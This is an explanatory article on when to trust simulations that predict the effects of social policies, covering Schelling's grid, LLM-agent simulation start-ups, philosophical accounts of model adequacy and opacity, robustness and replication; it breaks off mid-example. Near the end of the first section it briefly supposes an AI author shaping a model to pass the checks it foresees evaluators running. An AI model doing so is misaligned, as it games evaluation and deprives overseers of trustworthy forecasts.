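# Trusting simulations that predict the outcomes of a social policy or moral system

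## Simulated societies and the predictions asked of them

A social simulation is a computer model of a population that runs forward in time to show what follows from its assumptions. Finance ministries use them to estimate what a tax reform will cost, epidemiologists to compare school closures with vaccination, and sociologists to study how neighbourhoods or opinions form. Anyone can also simulate a law that no parliament has passed, or a moral code that no society has lived by, and present the output as a forecast. Every such model leaves out most of the target society, which is the real population whose response is being forecast, so people who receive the forecast need some reason to believe it. A simulation's author is the person, team or AI system that builds it and presents its results, and the evaluator is the person or body that must decide how far to believe those results.

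### Schelling's grid

The economist Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation is small enough to follow by hand. It starts with equal numbers of red and blue counters placed at random on a board like a chessboard, with some squares left empty. Each counter has up to eight neighbours and is satisfied if at least 30% of them share its colour. The program moves a dissatisfied counter to an empty square where it would be satisfied, and repeats this until every counter is satisfied.

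The threshold is mild, and on a random board only about one in seven of the counters with eight neighbours falls short of it. But each move changes the count for other counters. Suppose a red counter has three red neighbours out of eight, or 37.5%. If one of the three moves away and leaves an empty square, the counter has two out of seven, just under 29%, and has to move too. An arrival can have the same effect. A blue counter with two blue neighbours out of six drops to two out of seven when a red one settles next to it. Counters stop moving only when they have so many neighbours of their own colour that one departure doesn't push them below the threshold. By then the board has separated into red and blue blocks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013), Schelling found that both strong and mild preferences led to segregated grids.

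The model shows that weak preferences could divide a city sharply, so it is a mistake to conclude from a sharp division alone that residents are strongly prejudiced. It does not show what divided Chicago or any other city. It contains no rents, incomes, mortgage lenders or laws, so a housing officer could not use it to predict the effect of a rent subsidy.

### Four kinds of simulation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes equation-based simulations, in which general equations govern the whole system, from agent-based ones, in which each individual follows its own local rules. Four kinds of simulation matter for social policy, and not all of them fit neatly into one of these categories.

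Tax-and-benefit microsimulation starts from records of real households, usually from a survey or tax files. The program applies the current rules and then the proposed rules to every household, and adds up the differences in revenue and income. In the simplest versions, households don't change their behavior, so a tax rise never leads anyone to work less.

Economic equilibrium models consist of equations for what households buy and what firms produce. The computer searches for the prices at which supply matches demand in all markets at once. The modeller then changes a tax or a tariff, solves the equations again and compares the two solutions. People in these models react to prices, but a few types of household usually represent millions of different ones.

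In an agent-based model, such as Schelling's, many agents follow rules and interact, and social patterns result. The modeler can write any rules, which makes these models flexible but hard to constrain.

LLM-agent simulations are agent-based models in which a large language model (a program that has learned to produce text from vast amounts of human writing) supplies the agents' words and choices. *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins* (2026) proposes replacing hand-coded decision rules with language models. The modeller describes a person, such as a 58-year-old nurse who rents her flat, and asks the language model what she would do. The modeller no longer has to invent a rule for how a nurse responds to a rent subsidy, but nobody can find the rule by inspecting the program afterwards, a condition philosophers call epistemic opacity. A 2023 experiment from Stanford and Google drew wide attention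 to the idea. According to Huxiu's *AI开始预测人类* (2026), a Chinese overview of the field, 25 agents lived in a virtual town, one of them planned a party, and others who heard of it rearranged their day, though nobody had scripted any of this.

### Checking, fitting and forecasting

Verification means checking that a program does what its author says it does. If Schelling's program counted empty squares as neighbours of the wrong colour, verification should reveal the error. Validation, which a correctly written program can still fail, means checking that the model is close enough to the target society for a stated purpose, for instance by finding out whether families move when the mix of their street changes.

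"Calibration" has two senses. Calibrating a model means adjusting its parameters until its output matches known data. For example, an author might try thresholds of 20%, 30% and 40% and keep the one that best reproduces a census map. Forecasts are calibrated when events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. A model can be calibrated to known data without producing calibrated forecasts.

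The remaining term is treatment effect, the difference that a policy makes. Write $Y_1$ for the outcome with the policy and $Y_0$ for the outcome in the same place over the same period without it. The treatment effect is

$$\tau = Y_1 - Y_0.$$

Somebody who asks what a policy will do is asking for $\tau$, the difference between the outcome with the policy and the outcome without it, and nobody ever observes both outcomes. Suppose a county is considering housing vouchers, and a simulation predicts that the share of households in temporary accommodation two years later will be 3% with the vouchers and 4% without. The county adopts them, and two years later the share is 3%. This matches the prediction, but if the local economy improved in the meantime, the share might have been 3% without the vouchers too. In that case the vouchers achieved nothing, and the simulation was wrong about their effect,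 which is what the county wanted to know. A simulation can also get the effect exactly right and both levels wrong, for example by predicting 5% and 6% when the true figures are 3% and 4%.

Accurate predictions of outcomes are therefore neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for accurate predictions of effects. A policy's effect is the difference between the outcome with the policy and the outcome without it, and an evaluator observes only one of these. Comparing similar counties, or assigning the vouchers by lottery, can provide an estimate of the other. Forecasts about moral codes also depend on a comparison. The claim that a society would be happier if everyone gave away a tenth of their income compares that society with itself under its present habits.

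### What a model is for

People build social simulations for many purposes besides forecasting, and a model that serves one purpose well may be useless for another. Work on social simulation methods distinguishes seven purposes.

| Purpose | What the model has to deliver | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Correct statements about data that its author does not yet know | Election forecasts with a probability for each state |
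| Explanation | A possible causal chain from a starting point to a known outcome | A model of how temples in Bali coordinate farmers' use of water |
| Description | A partial record of what matters in one observed case | A model of a crisis at a British water company's pumping station |
| Theoretical exposition | General statements, tested by experiment on the model, about how some mechanisms behave | A survey of when extremists gain influence in models of opinion |
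| Illustration | One clear instance of an idea | Schelling's grid |
| Analogy | An informal way of thinking about something else | Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, as a picture of how cooperation evolves |
| Social learning | A shared understanding within a group | A model of grazing land that herders and foresters in northern Thailand developed with researchers |

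Prediction has a stricter meaning in this scheme than in everyday use, where anything a model outputs may be called a prediction. The model must work reliably, which implies that its author can say under what conditions it works. The modeller must not know the data when making the prediction, and the result must be accurate enough to be useful for its purpose. A prediction need not be a number. It can be that unemployment will rise, or that a party will not enter parliament, provided everyone can later agree whether it came true.

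The second condition excludes much of what modellers call testing. They commonly divide their data in two, fit the model to one part and check it against the other. Because they already have both parts, they can adjust the model and try again if the check goes badly, and those who never get a good fit tend not to publish. Such a model may well predict accurately, but nobody can tell until its forecasts are checked against data that did not exist, or that its author could not see, when the forecasts were made.

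The strict definition does not require the model to resemble its target. Scientists could predict the pressure of a gas from its volume and temperature long before anyone explained the relation by the motion of molecules. A social model that omits almost everything about a society might in principle earn trust in the same way, through a record of successful predictions.

A model built for one purpose needs a new justification when it is used for another, because the earlier work tested something else. Modelers adjust an explanatory model until it reproduces past events, and in doing so they probably build in some of the accidents of those events. A model meant as an illustration needs to work only once, in a case the modeler chose. In 1972 a group working for the Club of Rome, an association concerned with global problems, published a book presenting a world model to show how delayed feedback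 between population, industry and resources could end in collapse. The model had no price mechanism and no innovation. The group denied that its graphs were exact predictions but also called the model useful to decision-makers, and much of the public debate treated it as a forecast. A change of purpose went better in the Cévennes, in southern France, where researchers had built an agent-based model to support role-playing sessions about pine trees encroaching on pasture. When farmers asked to use it to draw up an actual management plan, the researchers designed a new version with finer spatial detail.

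### Simulated populations for sale

Companies now promote LLM-agent simulations mostly as tools for prediction. In *The Simulation Company*, the start-up Simile announces a $100 million funding round, describes its product as the first AI simulation of society, and promises a model that "predicts human behavior in any situation, at any scale". It lists testing "policy changes" among the product's present uses. Qubit's *Mi történik, ha AI-másolatot készítenek 8 milliárd emberről*, a Hungarian news report, includes the effects of political decisions and epidemics among the things the company hopes to model. In Sequoia Capital's *Simulating Humans at Scale*, Simile's chief executive, Joon Sung Park, talks of simulations that "really help guide the society".

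Simile builds its agents from two-hour interviews with 1,000 real people and, through the polling firm Gallup, input from a few million more, according to The Next Web's *To find out what customers think* (2026). The pharmacy chain CVS Health used 400,000 of these "agentic twins" to look for ways to get patients to take their medicine. Simile puts its accuracy at 85% to 99%, but no independent party has confirmed that range. The partnership with Gallup also covers simulated public answers to policy questions, according to Mediafax's *Un startup din Silicon Valley vrea să înlocuiască sondajele de opinie*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. Simulating what people would say about a rent subsidy does not predict what the subsidy would do to rents.

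Aaru, which three teenagers founded in 2024, claims that its simulations often predict behaviour better than asking people does (Aaru, *What we're doing here*). A client names the decision, what would count as success and the populations that can affect it, and then writes the questions (Aaru, *How a simulation works*). For elections, the company used census data to recreate a district's voters, gave each agent hundreds of traits and let the agents gather the kind of news those voters would read. Albergotti's *No people, no problem* (2024) reported that this method came within 371 votes of the result in a New York congressional primary. Roytburg's *A 21-year-old cofounder's sales pitch to clients* (2026) reported that Aaru came within 2,000 votes of the result in the city's mayoral primary.

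Both of those reports appeared after the votes were in. *An AI polling startup makes its predictions for the 2024 US election* (Chua, 2024) published Aaru's probabilities on the eve of the vote, which makes them a much better test. They pointed to a narrow win for Kamala Harris, and Huxiu counts the forecast as a plain failure, which is a little harsh. Aaru gave odds for seven contested states and three Senate races, and its favourite won five of the ten. If its probabilities were well calibrated, we would expect between six and seven wins. But the favourites in Pennsylvania and Wisconsin were close to even, at 52.4% and 50.9%. States also tend to swing together, so the ten races amount to far fewer than ten separate tests, and one election is too little evidence to tell whether Aaru's probabilities are reliable.

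Aaru reruns old surveys for prospective clients without seeing the answers. Its main example is a study of wealthy families by the accounting firm EY, in which 82% of respondents said they would keep their parents' wealth manager after an inheritance. The real figure, Aaru's president Ned Koh told Roytburg, is 20% to 30%, and the simulation gave about 40%, which is closer than the survey but still well off. Huxiu, however, presents the same exercise as a success because the simulation agreed closely with the original survey. On the inheritance question, agreement with the survey would have been an error, so a buyer needs to know in advance whether a simulation will be judged against survey answers or actual behavior. An old survey is also a weak test because a language model may have been trained on the published findings. Koh concedes that Aaru tried to simulate Donald Trump and Jerome Powell,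 then head of the US central bank, and could not predict what they would do. That matters for policy, where outcomes can depend heavily on a few officials.

*MatrAIx* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest of these populations and makes the most modest claims. It has 8.3 billion persona records, about one for every person alive, with 1,290 attributes such as age, language and tolerance of risk. The records are meant for testing AI systems and digital products on varied users before release. In a controlled study of 400 trials, the agents correctly showed or withheld the behaviour in their assigned profile 91.5% of the time. This result is closer to verification than to validation, because it measures whether agents follow their profiles, not whether real people with those profiles would act the same way. In describing its long-term aim of one profile per person, the project's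 page calls simulation "a tool for exploration, not a replacement for real people".

Academic opinion is closer to that caution than to the sales pages. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue for language-model simulations in *Position* and consider them ready for preliminary and exploratory studies, but grant that results so far have been limited. Co-author Michael Bernstein is also a founder of Simile. In September, Gupta (2026) reported in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* that digital twins in a new study did not yet reproduce the views of the individuals they copied.

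Suppose a county council receives a forecast of the effects of housing vouchers from a simulation far better than any of these. The model still leaves out most of the county, so the council needs a reason to trust it. That reason might come from the model's structure, its record, trials on real people, or some combination, and the council has to decide how much weight to give each. If the council doubts an economist's model, it can hire a second economist. But if the author is an AI system that knows more economics than either economist and can foresee which checks the council can run, the council may be unable to tell a sound model from one the AI shaped to pass those checks.

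## Philosophical accounts of when to trust a simplified model

Some omissions don't affect a simulation's forecast, and a little algebra shows which ones. The council therefore has no reason to reject a forecast merely because the simulation leaves out most of the county.

### When an omission does no harm

Let $\hat Y_1$ and $\hat Y_0$ be the simulated outcomes with and without the policy, and let $e_1$ and $e_0$ be their errors:

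$$\hat Y_1 = Y_1 + e_1, \qquad \hat Y_0 = Y_0 + e_0.$$

Subtracting one from the other gives the simulated treatment effect:

$$\hat\tau = \hat Y_1 - \hat Y_0 = \tau + (e_1 - e_0).$$

The error in the effect is therefore $e_1 - e_0$. If the two errors are equal, they cancel, which is why the voucher forecast was right about the effect even though it was wrong about both levels.

A household that earns 1,500 a month and pays 800 in rent has 700 left. If it receives a cash transfer of 100 a month and the transfer has no effect on rents, it has 800 left, a gain of 100. A model that puts the rent at 600 instead of 800 predicts that the household will have 900 left without the transfer and 1,000 with it. Both figures are 200 too high, so the predicted gain is still 100.

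Suppose that landlords respond to the transfer by raising rents by 60. The household ends up with 740, so the true gain is 40. A model that starts with the correct rent but holds it fixed predicts 700 without the transfer and 800 with it. Its errors are 0 and 60, far smaller than the errors of 200 above, but they don't cancel, so the predicted gain is 100, two and a half times the true gain.

Leaving out rents distorts the result here because the policy changes them. Leaving out a feature that the policy doesn't change can also distort the result, if that feature affects how well the policy works. If only 70% of eligible households claim the transfer, because the form is long, but every simulated household claims it, then with rents fixed the average gain per eligible household is 70, while the model gives 100. A model can therefore omit a feature if the feature would add the same amount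 to the outcome with the policy as without it. A model of the transfer can omit the weather, the football club and probably most other details of the town, but it has to include the landlords.

This identifies the question an evaluator should ask but doesn't answer it. Before a county adopts a new policy, its records can reveal $e_0$ at best. The other error, $e_1$, concerns a society that does not exist yet, so any belief about the difference between the two errors needs further argument. Philosophers of science disagree about what that argument could be.

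### Judging a model by its purpose

*Model Evaluation* (Parker, 2020) starts from the premise that a model may serve one purpose well and another badly. Modellers usually already know that their model is false, since it contains idealisations and deliberate gaps, so it makes little sense to look for evidence that it is true. Evidence can instead support the narrower hypothesis that the model is adequate for a particular purpose.

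Parker defines adequacy in two ways. A model is adequate in a single instance if using it on that occasion achieves the purpose, even if the same method would usually fail. It is adequate for a type of use if people who use it in that way, in those circumstances, are very likely to achieve the purpose. Her example is a storm-surge model that forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center use to predict whether the sea will exceed hazardous levels at particular places within 48 hours. One correct warning shows only that the model was adequate in that instance, but a council about to spend money based on a forecast wants a model that is adequate for that type of use.

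The purpose also determines how large $e_1 - e_0$ may be. If the council would pay for any gain above 30 a month, the model without landlords leads it to the right decision, because 40 and 100 are both above 30. If the council requires a gain of 50, the same error leads it to the wrong decision. Climate scientists make this kind of distinction. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose? (2022)*, a conference talk, describes how they excluded some models or gave them less weight when estimating future warming, but not when estimating some other variables.

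On the adequacy-for-purpose account, a model has to suit its user as well as its target. Very accurate equations may still be too complicated for the user to draw an explanation from them. So a simulation could be adequate for the team that built it but inadequate for the council that uses it. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, argues that adequacy for purpose can fail as a standard when one group generates data and another uses them. The case comes from microbiome research, but in policy modelling, too, the people who know the model are often not the people who know the purpose.

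Parker's main policy example is a computer model of the Rhine delta in the Netherlands, which a team used to screen and rank water policies to the end of this century. The model had to be fast because the team had five years to explore many courses of action. The team checked whether one component, when run for past years, correctly put the water in key lakes above or below the levels at which serious damage begins. Nobody could test the long-range projections directly, since they covered several climate scenarios and at most one will happen. So the team asked whether the model's responses to interventions, such as a change to the dikes, looked plausible to experts and stakeholders. This checks the predicted effect of an intervention as well as the water level, but it can't expose a mistake that the experts share. The team declared the model adequate after answering yes to a list of questions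 but, as Parker notes, did not explain why those answers together were enough.

When evaluators cannot test a model directly, they look at how it performs elsewhere and must decide how much that tells them. Parker imagines a model of how radioactive material would spread from a damaged reactor. The model may have worked well for other materials over flat country, but that is weak evidence that it will work for a reactor among hills. Parker identifies which hypothesis needs evidence, but does not settle how an evaluator could get enough of it for a policy nobody has tried.

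### Computations nobody can follow

An evaluator who suspects that the landlords are missing could try to trace the simulation from its assumptions to its result. Parker's 2024 handbook chapter, *Model Evaluation*, lists opacity among the obstacles to judging a model. The philosopher Paul Humphreys introduced the idea into the debate about simulation. He calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly the steps that bear on whether to believe the result. The process is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. A simulation of one million people who each make ten choices a day for ten years contains 36.5 billion choices. Checking one every second without a break would take a person more than 1,100 years.

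Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, make the definition more exact. They treat a simulation run as a very long argument from assumptions to a result, and call the run opaque to people who cannot access and check every step. Most simulations are opaque to everybody by this definition, although a program that only prints a greeting is not opaque to someone who knows the computer's circuits.

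Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objects that this only restates the familiar problem that nobody can do verification by hand. He imagines a super-scientist, Susan, who knows and has checked every computation in a run. She knows that some variable rose above 1 at a certain step, but she may not know which earlier values made it rise, or what would have happened if one of them had been different. Beisbart therefore defines a method as opaque to the extent that average scientists find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. On this view, understanding includes being able to work out what would follow from slightly different assumptions.

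Beisbart's example is a British climate model that projected a sea level rise of 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. Scientists know the model's equations and starting conditions, and they have reason to think the program solves the equations well enough, so in one sense they know why it produced that figure. But they can't work out in their heads how treating clouds differently would change it. They can run the model again with the change, which takes a lot of computer time, and Beisbart thinks the need to do so is a sign of opacity.

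Beisbart's definition is more useful for policy forecasts because $e_1 - e_0$ depends on what changes when the policy arrives. An evaluator who can work out how the simulated budgets would look if landlords could raise rents doesn't need to follow all 36.5 billion choices, and checking them all may not provide the answer. Schelling's grid, for example, is small enough to check by hand, but its outcome still surprises people. LLM-agent simulations are harder to understand because they lack even what Beisbart considers the easy part, knowing how one state of the model leads to the next. Climate modellers can write down the rules for this, but the simulated nurse follows no rule that anyone can inspect.

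Julian Newman, whose view Durán and Formanek discuss, regards opacity as a symptom of poor software practice and maintains that "well architected software is not epistemically opaque". If programmers divide a model into parts with separate jobs, other people can test the rent routine without reading the tax routine. Durán and Formanek reply that good engineering also creates some opacity, because it deliberately hides the details of one part from people who work on another. Newman's advice is still good, and an evaluator should be suspicious of an author who ignores it. But following it wouldn't make the result of Schelling's grid less surprising, because the program is already short and clean and the difficulty comes from the way the counters affect one another. The advice also doesn't help much with a language model, whose behaviour comes from training and not from a design that a programmer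 could tidy up.

### Reliability in place of insight

Durán and Formanek accept that nobody can follow the computation and look for other reasons to believe its result. They start from process reliabilism, the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that people are justified in a belief if they formed it by a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compares such a process to a good espresso machine. If a reliable machine made today's good cup, tomorrow's will probably be good too, but we can't expect that if a bad machine made today's cup by luck. Durán and Formanek's version, *computational reliabilism*, holds that researchers are justified in believing a simulation's results if the simulation gives trustworthy results most of the time.

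Goldman does not require people to know that the process behind their beliefs is reliable. Durán and Formanek are stricter, and want reasons for trusting the methods used to show that a simulation is reliable. They use Schelling's model as an example. If the routine meant to scatter the counters at random doesn't do so, nobody should trust the results. Trust in the results therefore depends on trust in the routine, which depends on trust in something else. They admit they cannot say where this chain ends.

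They name four sources of reliability:

- **Verification and validation.** Durán and Formanek count these among the stronger sources because they depend on mathematics.
- **Robustness analysis.** Modellers build several models with different structures and see which results appear in all of them.
- **A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations.** Techniques have track records. A method that has worked in many earlier simulations brings some credit to a new one, and past failures show modellers what to avoid.
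- **Expert knowledge.** Experts choose and approve the assumptions, and they decide what range of results is acceptable. On its own this source is rather weak, because an expert's judgement can be idiosyncratic.

In physics and engineering these sources can together provide strong support, but each provides less for a social simulation. Verification can establish that a gain of 100 follows from a model without landlords, but knowing this would not help the council. Beisbart points out that surveying the computation could provide only this conditional kind of justification, and that Durán and Formanek overlook the gap when they offer validation as an answer to opacity. Theory also helps less because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, simulations in the physical sciences often start from an accepted theory, while social scientists tend to build agent-based models where no established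 quantitative theory exists.

If the experts we rely on accept only results within the range they expected, they can never learn from a simulation that they were wrong. Finding such errors is one of the better reasons to run a simulation. According to the encyclopedia, John Symons and Ramón Alvarado also deny that a simulation is trustworthy just because the people and methods behind it are. We judge a person's arithmetic by how often they get the sum right, not by whether the rules of arithmetic are sound, and Symons and Alvarado want the same kind of evidence for each simulation.

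It is also unclear which process has to be reliable. The same forecast comes from a particular program, from a team with certain habits and from agent-based modelling in general, and these may have very different success rates. Critics of reliabilism call this the generality problem. In *The Multidimensional Epistemology of Computer Simulations*, Imbert (2019) suggests part of an answer by arguing that evaluators should judge the whole inquiry, because it can fail at computational, mathematical, representational and social stages. For instance, a stray electrical disturbance can alter a single bit, or an algorithm may not suit the machine that runs it. On this view, choosing which runs to publish is also part of the process. An author who tries fifty versions of a model and presents the most attractive one is following an unreliable process, however good the program is.

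### Agreement between models

Robustness looks like the most promising of the four sources for social policy, because it needs no data from the future. The biologist Richard Levins proposed the idea in 1966 for models of animal and plant populations, which all simplify heavily. He wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies", meaning that if several models simplify in different ways and still agree, the result probably doesn't depend on any one simplification.

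Michael Weisberg later turned the idea into a procedure, which Durán and Formanek adopt. Modellers first examine a group of models for a result they all share. They then look for the common structure that produces it, and state a conditional claim that, other things being equal, the result will follow wherever this structure exists. Weisberg wants the models to differ substantially in structure, not just in a few parameter values. His conditional doesn't specify how often the structure occurs in the world.

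Durán and Formanek discuss two epidemic models for Italy. One is an agent-based model with detailed households and contacts. The other divides the population into regions linked by travel and treats people within a region as much more alike. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, but the regional model predicted 5 to 10% more infections, a difference the researchers who ran the models could trace to its cruder treatment of contacts. Durán and Formanek conclude that the core structures of both models correspond very well to the actual timing of the epidemic. This conclusion is too strong, because agreement between two simulations doesn't show that either matches a real epidemic. Both models were also given exactly the same initial and boundary conditions, so a mistake in those would have affected both.

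Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober had made the general objection in 1993. If we know that one of the models is true, any result common to all of them must also be true. But if every model is false, as every simplified model of a society is, their agreement may only reflect a shared assumption. If each of five models has a 30% chance of getting the direction of an effect wrong, and their errors are independent, the chance that all five are wrong is $0.3^5$, or about one in 400. If instead they share an assumption that has a 30% chance of being false, and all five get the direction wrong when it is false, that chance is at least 30%. Five models of the cash transfer that hold rents fixed will all predict a gain of about 100 and be off by 60.

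How much robustness counts therefore depends on how the models differ, and somebody has to judge those differences. Durán and Formanek count the ease of producing many varied models by computer as an advantage. It helps an honest author, but an author who wanted a particular answer could produce a hundred models that differ in everything except the assumption that matters. An evaluator who hadn't thought of landlords would find their agreement impressive. Measuring how far a result moves when assumptions change has the same limit, because it covers only the assumptions that somebody thought to change.

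### Errors that nobody can locate

Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg argued in 2010 that when a large climate model makes a mistake, it is often impossible to find the faulty part and replace it. The parts exchange results continually, programmers have added patches to make them work together, and much of the code comes from older models. Scientists can see how well the whole model fits the data, but cannot trace its success or failure to one assumption. Philosophers call this view *holism*.

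A small example shows why this matters for treatment effects. The household from before earns 1,500, pays 800 in rent and has 700 left. A model puts its earnings at 1,700 and its rent at 1,000. Both figures are 200 too high, so the model also leaves the household with 700, which matches the data. Now the government offers to pay half of everyone's rent. The household would gain 400, but the model predicts 500, because the two errors cancel only under the old policy. If somebody corrects the earnings alone, the model predicts 500 left under the old policy instead of 700. The fit gets worse, and a modeller who judged by fit would put the wrong earnings back.

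Wage and rent records would expose both errors in this case. Parker describes engineers doing something similar when they test each component of a model against a standard set in advance, such as staying within 5% of the observed values. But she adds that a large error in one component need not count against the model if the modellers expect another component to compensate for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Winsberg has pointed out that modellers sometimes choose equations partly because the equations offset errors in the numerical method. Modellers then cannot separate validation from verification, because they cannot check first that the equations are right and then that the computer solves them correctly.

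Newman would see this kind of holism as another sign of bad design, and a social model with clearly separate parts would be easier to examine. But many of those parts would represent things nobody has measured, such as how much one tenant's decision to move influences the neighbours. An evaluator who can't test the parts has to judge the model by how the whole has performed.

### A record on similar problems

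Reliabilism depends on a record of success under similar conditions. In Goldman's example, we can trust an espresso machine because it has made good coffee before and tomorrow's conditions will be much the same. Durán and Formanek say that a reliable process is likely to remain reliable in a *similar* situation, and they warn that a method with a good history in one field may fail in a completely different one. Parker's second sense of adequacy also requires such a record, because the direct way to test it is to examine a sample of uses of the relevant type.

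An evaluator needs a fairly large sample of forecasts to judge how reliable a model is. A model that predicts the direction of an effect correctly 90% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting 28 independent forecasts in a row right, so ruling out a success rate of 90% or lower at the usual 5% level takes 29 independent forecasts, all correct. Storm-surge forecasters get new cases every hurricane season, on the same coasts and with the same physics. But a county may introduce housing vouchers only once in a generation, and it is hard to say whether a voucher scheme in another country, or a tax credit at home, is similar enough to count. If the model's author is an AI system, its developer may have replaced it several times before the first results arrive.

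## Code checks, replication and sensitivity tests

A council can examine a simulation before the policy takes effect, when there are no outcomes to compare with the forecast. It can test the program, have someone else rebuild it, and vary the inputs to see how much the results change. None of these checks requires data from the county.

### Testing and describing the program

Verification mostly means running the program on cases where the tester knows the right answer. A cash transfer of zero must produce a gain of exactly zero. In Schelling's grid, nobody should move if the threshold is 0%, and the number of red counters must be the same at the end as at the start. Programmers also run the code twice with the same seed, the number that starts the random-number generator. If the results differ, something is usually wrong.

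These tests find errors but can't show that none remain. Edmonds and Hales (2003), in *Replication, Replication and Replication*, note that machines had proved programs correct only in extremely simple cases, without random numbers or outside input. An AI author may one day be able to supply such a proof for a large simulation, but it would establish only that the program matches its specification.

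Checking a program against its description requires a complete description. Ecologists led by Volker Grimm published a standard format for such descriptions in 2006, the ODD protocol ("overview, design concepts, details"). The overview gives the model's purpose, the variables that describe each agent and the order in which things happen. The design concepts include what agents can sense and which processes are random. The details include the starting state, the input data and a description of every sub-model that is complete enough for a stranger to program it.

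In an ordinary description of Schelling's grid, dissatisfied counters move to squares where they would be satisfied. A programmer also needs to know which counter moves first, whether it takes the nearest suitable square or a random one, and what it does if no square is suitable. The protocol requires the author to answer such questions, but it includes no check on whether the answers are good. Rossiter, Noble and Bell (2010), in *Social Simulations*, point out that protocols of this kind don't consistently cover why a modeller chose a particular combination of techniques, and can give the impression that a more detailed account means better science.

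### Making two models agree

A stronger test is to have other people write the program again. *Aligning simulation models* (Axtell, Axelrod and colleagues, 1996) introduced a version of this called "docking", in which researchers try to make two separately built models produce the same results. The paper starts with Axelrod's model of how culture spreads. Each agent has a place on a grid and a short list of cultural features, such as language or dress. Neighbours who share more features interact more often, and in each interaction one copies a feature from the other. Neighbours with nothing in common never interact, so the grid can settle into regions with different cultures.

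The other model was Epstein and Axtell's Sugarscape, a much more complex artificial society whose agents also gather food, migrate, trade and fight. The team modified Sugarscape until it reproduced Axelrod's results. They could then switch on some of its other mechanisms and see whether those results still held.

Replicating a simulation requires deciding what counts as the same result, because two programs that use random numbers will rarely produce identical output. Under one standard, distributional equivalence, statistical tests must detect no difference between the two sets of results. A weaker standard, relational equivalence, requires only that both sets show the same relationships, for example that the number of cultures falls as the grid grows. Tests for distributional equivalence can miss a real difference when there are few runs, so an evaluator should ask how many runs support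 a claimed match.

### A rebuild that didn't match

Edmonds and Hales rebuilt a model of cooperation that Rick Riolo, Michael Cohen and Robert Axelrod had published in *Nature* in 2001. It has 100 agents. Each has a tag, which is a number between 0 and 1 that others can see, and a tolerance. Each generation, an agent meets a few others at random and donates to those whose tags differ from its own by no more than its tolerance. A donation lowers the giver's score by 0.1 and raises the recipient's by 1. The program then compares each agent with another chosen at random, and the one with the higher score gets an offspring, which inherits its tag and tolerance apart from occasional mutations. Agents never repay donations, yet in the published runs with three or more meetings per agent per generation, they donated in over 70% of meetings.

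Edmonds and Hales wrote two independent versions of the model, which agreed with each other but not with the article. With two meetings per generation, the published donation rate was 4.3%, while both new versions gave 42.6%. Two programmers are unlikely to make the same mistake independently, so the discrepancy probably came from the article's description of the model.

In the article, the agent with the higher score has the offspring, but the rule for equal scores is missing. Edmonds and Hales tried three rules: choose at random, favour the agent whose turn it is, or favour the agent drawn for comparison.

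| Meetings per generation | Published donation rate | Rebuild, random choice | Rebuild, agent whose turn it is | Rebuild, agent drawn for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1% | 5.1% | 2.1% | 6.0% |
| 2 | 4.3% | 42.6% | 4.4% | 49.6% |
| 3 | 73.6% | 73.7% | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| 10 | 79.2% | 79.4% | 79.4% | 79.4% |

The original program almost certainly favoured the agent whose turn it was. Ties probably matter most when agents meet few others, because many agents then end the generation with a score of zero.

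After matching the model, Edmonds and Hales tested changes to its rules. In the original, even an agent with zero tolerance had to donate to any agent with exactly the same tag, and many agents shared a tag because offspring inherit them. When they required the difference between tags to be strictly less than the tolerance, donations fell to 0.0% at every setting they tried. In another test, they kept the original donation rule but added a tiny random change to the tag at each birth, so that offspring were no longer exact copies. With the number of meetings set to three, this reduced donations from 73.7% to 4.0%.

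The original article concluded that helping sufficiently similar others can sustain cooperation even when the help is not repaid. According to Edmonds and Hales, the model supports a narrower claim: cooperation can arise if agents must donate to others with identical tags, and if groups with identical tags can copy themselves exactly. This matters for drawing lessons about human groups, whose members are never identical.

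With the number of meetings set to three, the first rebuild had matched the article to within 0.1 percentage points. An evaluator who checked only that result would have had no reason to look further. Edmonds and Hales found the mismatch because they repeated the whole range of published settings, and they found the more serious weakness only when they changed the rules.

Edmonds and Hales conclude that a simulation cannot be trusted unless it has been independently replicated. Few agent-based models meet that standard. Wilensky and Rand (2007) report in *Making Models Match* that, apart from a few classics, most have never been replicated by anyone but their original developer.

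Even classic simulations can be hard to reproduce. A post on the mathematics blog *Un peu de math* describes a rebuild of Axelrod's first prisoner's dilemma tournament in which Tit for Tat, the original winner, came eighth, though the top eight performed very similarly. No source code survives and some strategies are only vaguely described, so nobody can tell whether the original result or the rebuild is wrong. The second tournament was not systematically reproduced until 2025, when *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* reported that the original field of entries was especially favourable to Tit for Tat. In *Appearances can be deceiving*, Galan and Izquierdo (2005) got the opposite of Axelrod's results on social norms just by running his model for longer.

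An evaluator without programmers could ask an AI system to rebuild the simulation. But if the same system wrote the original, it may fill a gap such as the missing tie rule the same way both times, so a match would prove very little. Edmonds and Hales's two versions were informative because different people wrote them.

### Which inputs matter

Edmonds and Hales changed one thing at a time. In global sensitivity analysis, the modeller varies all the uncertain inputs together and works out how much of the variation in the output comes from each. The usual measure is the first-order Sobol index. For an input $X_i$ and an output $G$, it is

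$$S_i = \frac{\operatorname{Var}\big(E[G \mid X_i]\big)}{\operatorname{Var}(G)}.$$

To calculate the numerator, we fix $X_i$ at one value and average the output over all the other inputs. We do the same for every other value of $X_i$ and take the variance of those averages. Dividing this by the output's total variance gives the share of that variance that $X_i$ accounts for on its own.

For the cash transfer of 100 a month, let $u$ be the share of eligible households that claim it and $r$ the amount by which landlords raise claimants' rents. The average gain per eligible household is $G = u(100 - r)$. Suppose $u$ is equally likely to be 0.6 or 1, $r$ is equally likely to be 0 or 60, and the two are independent.

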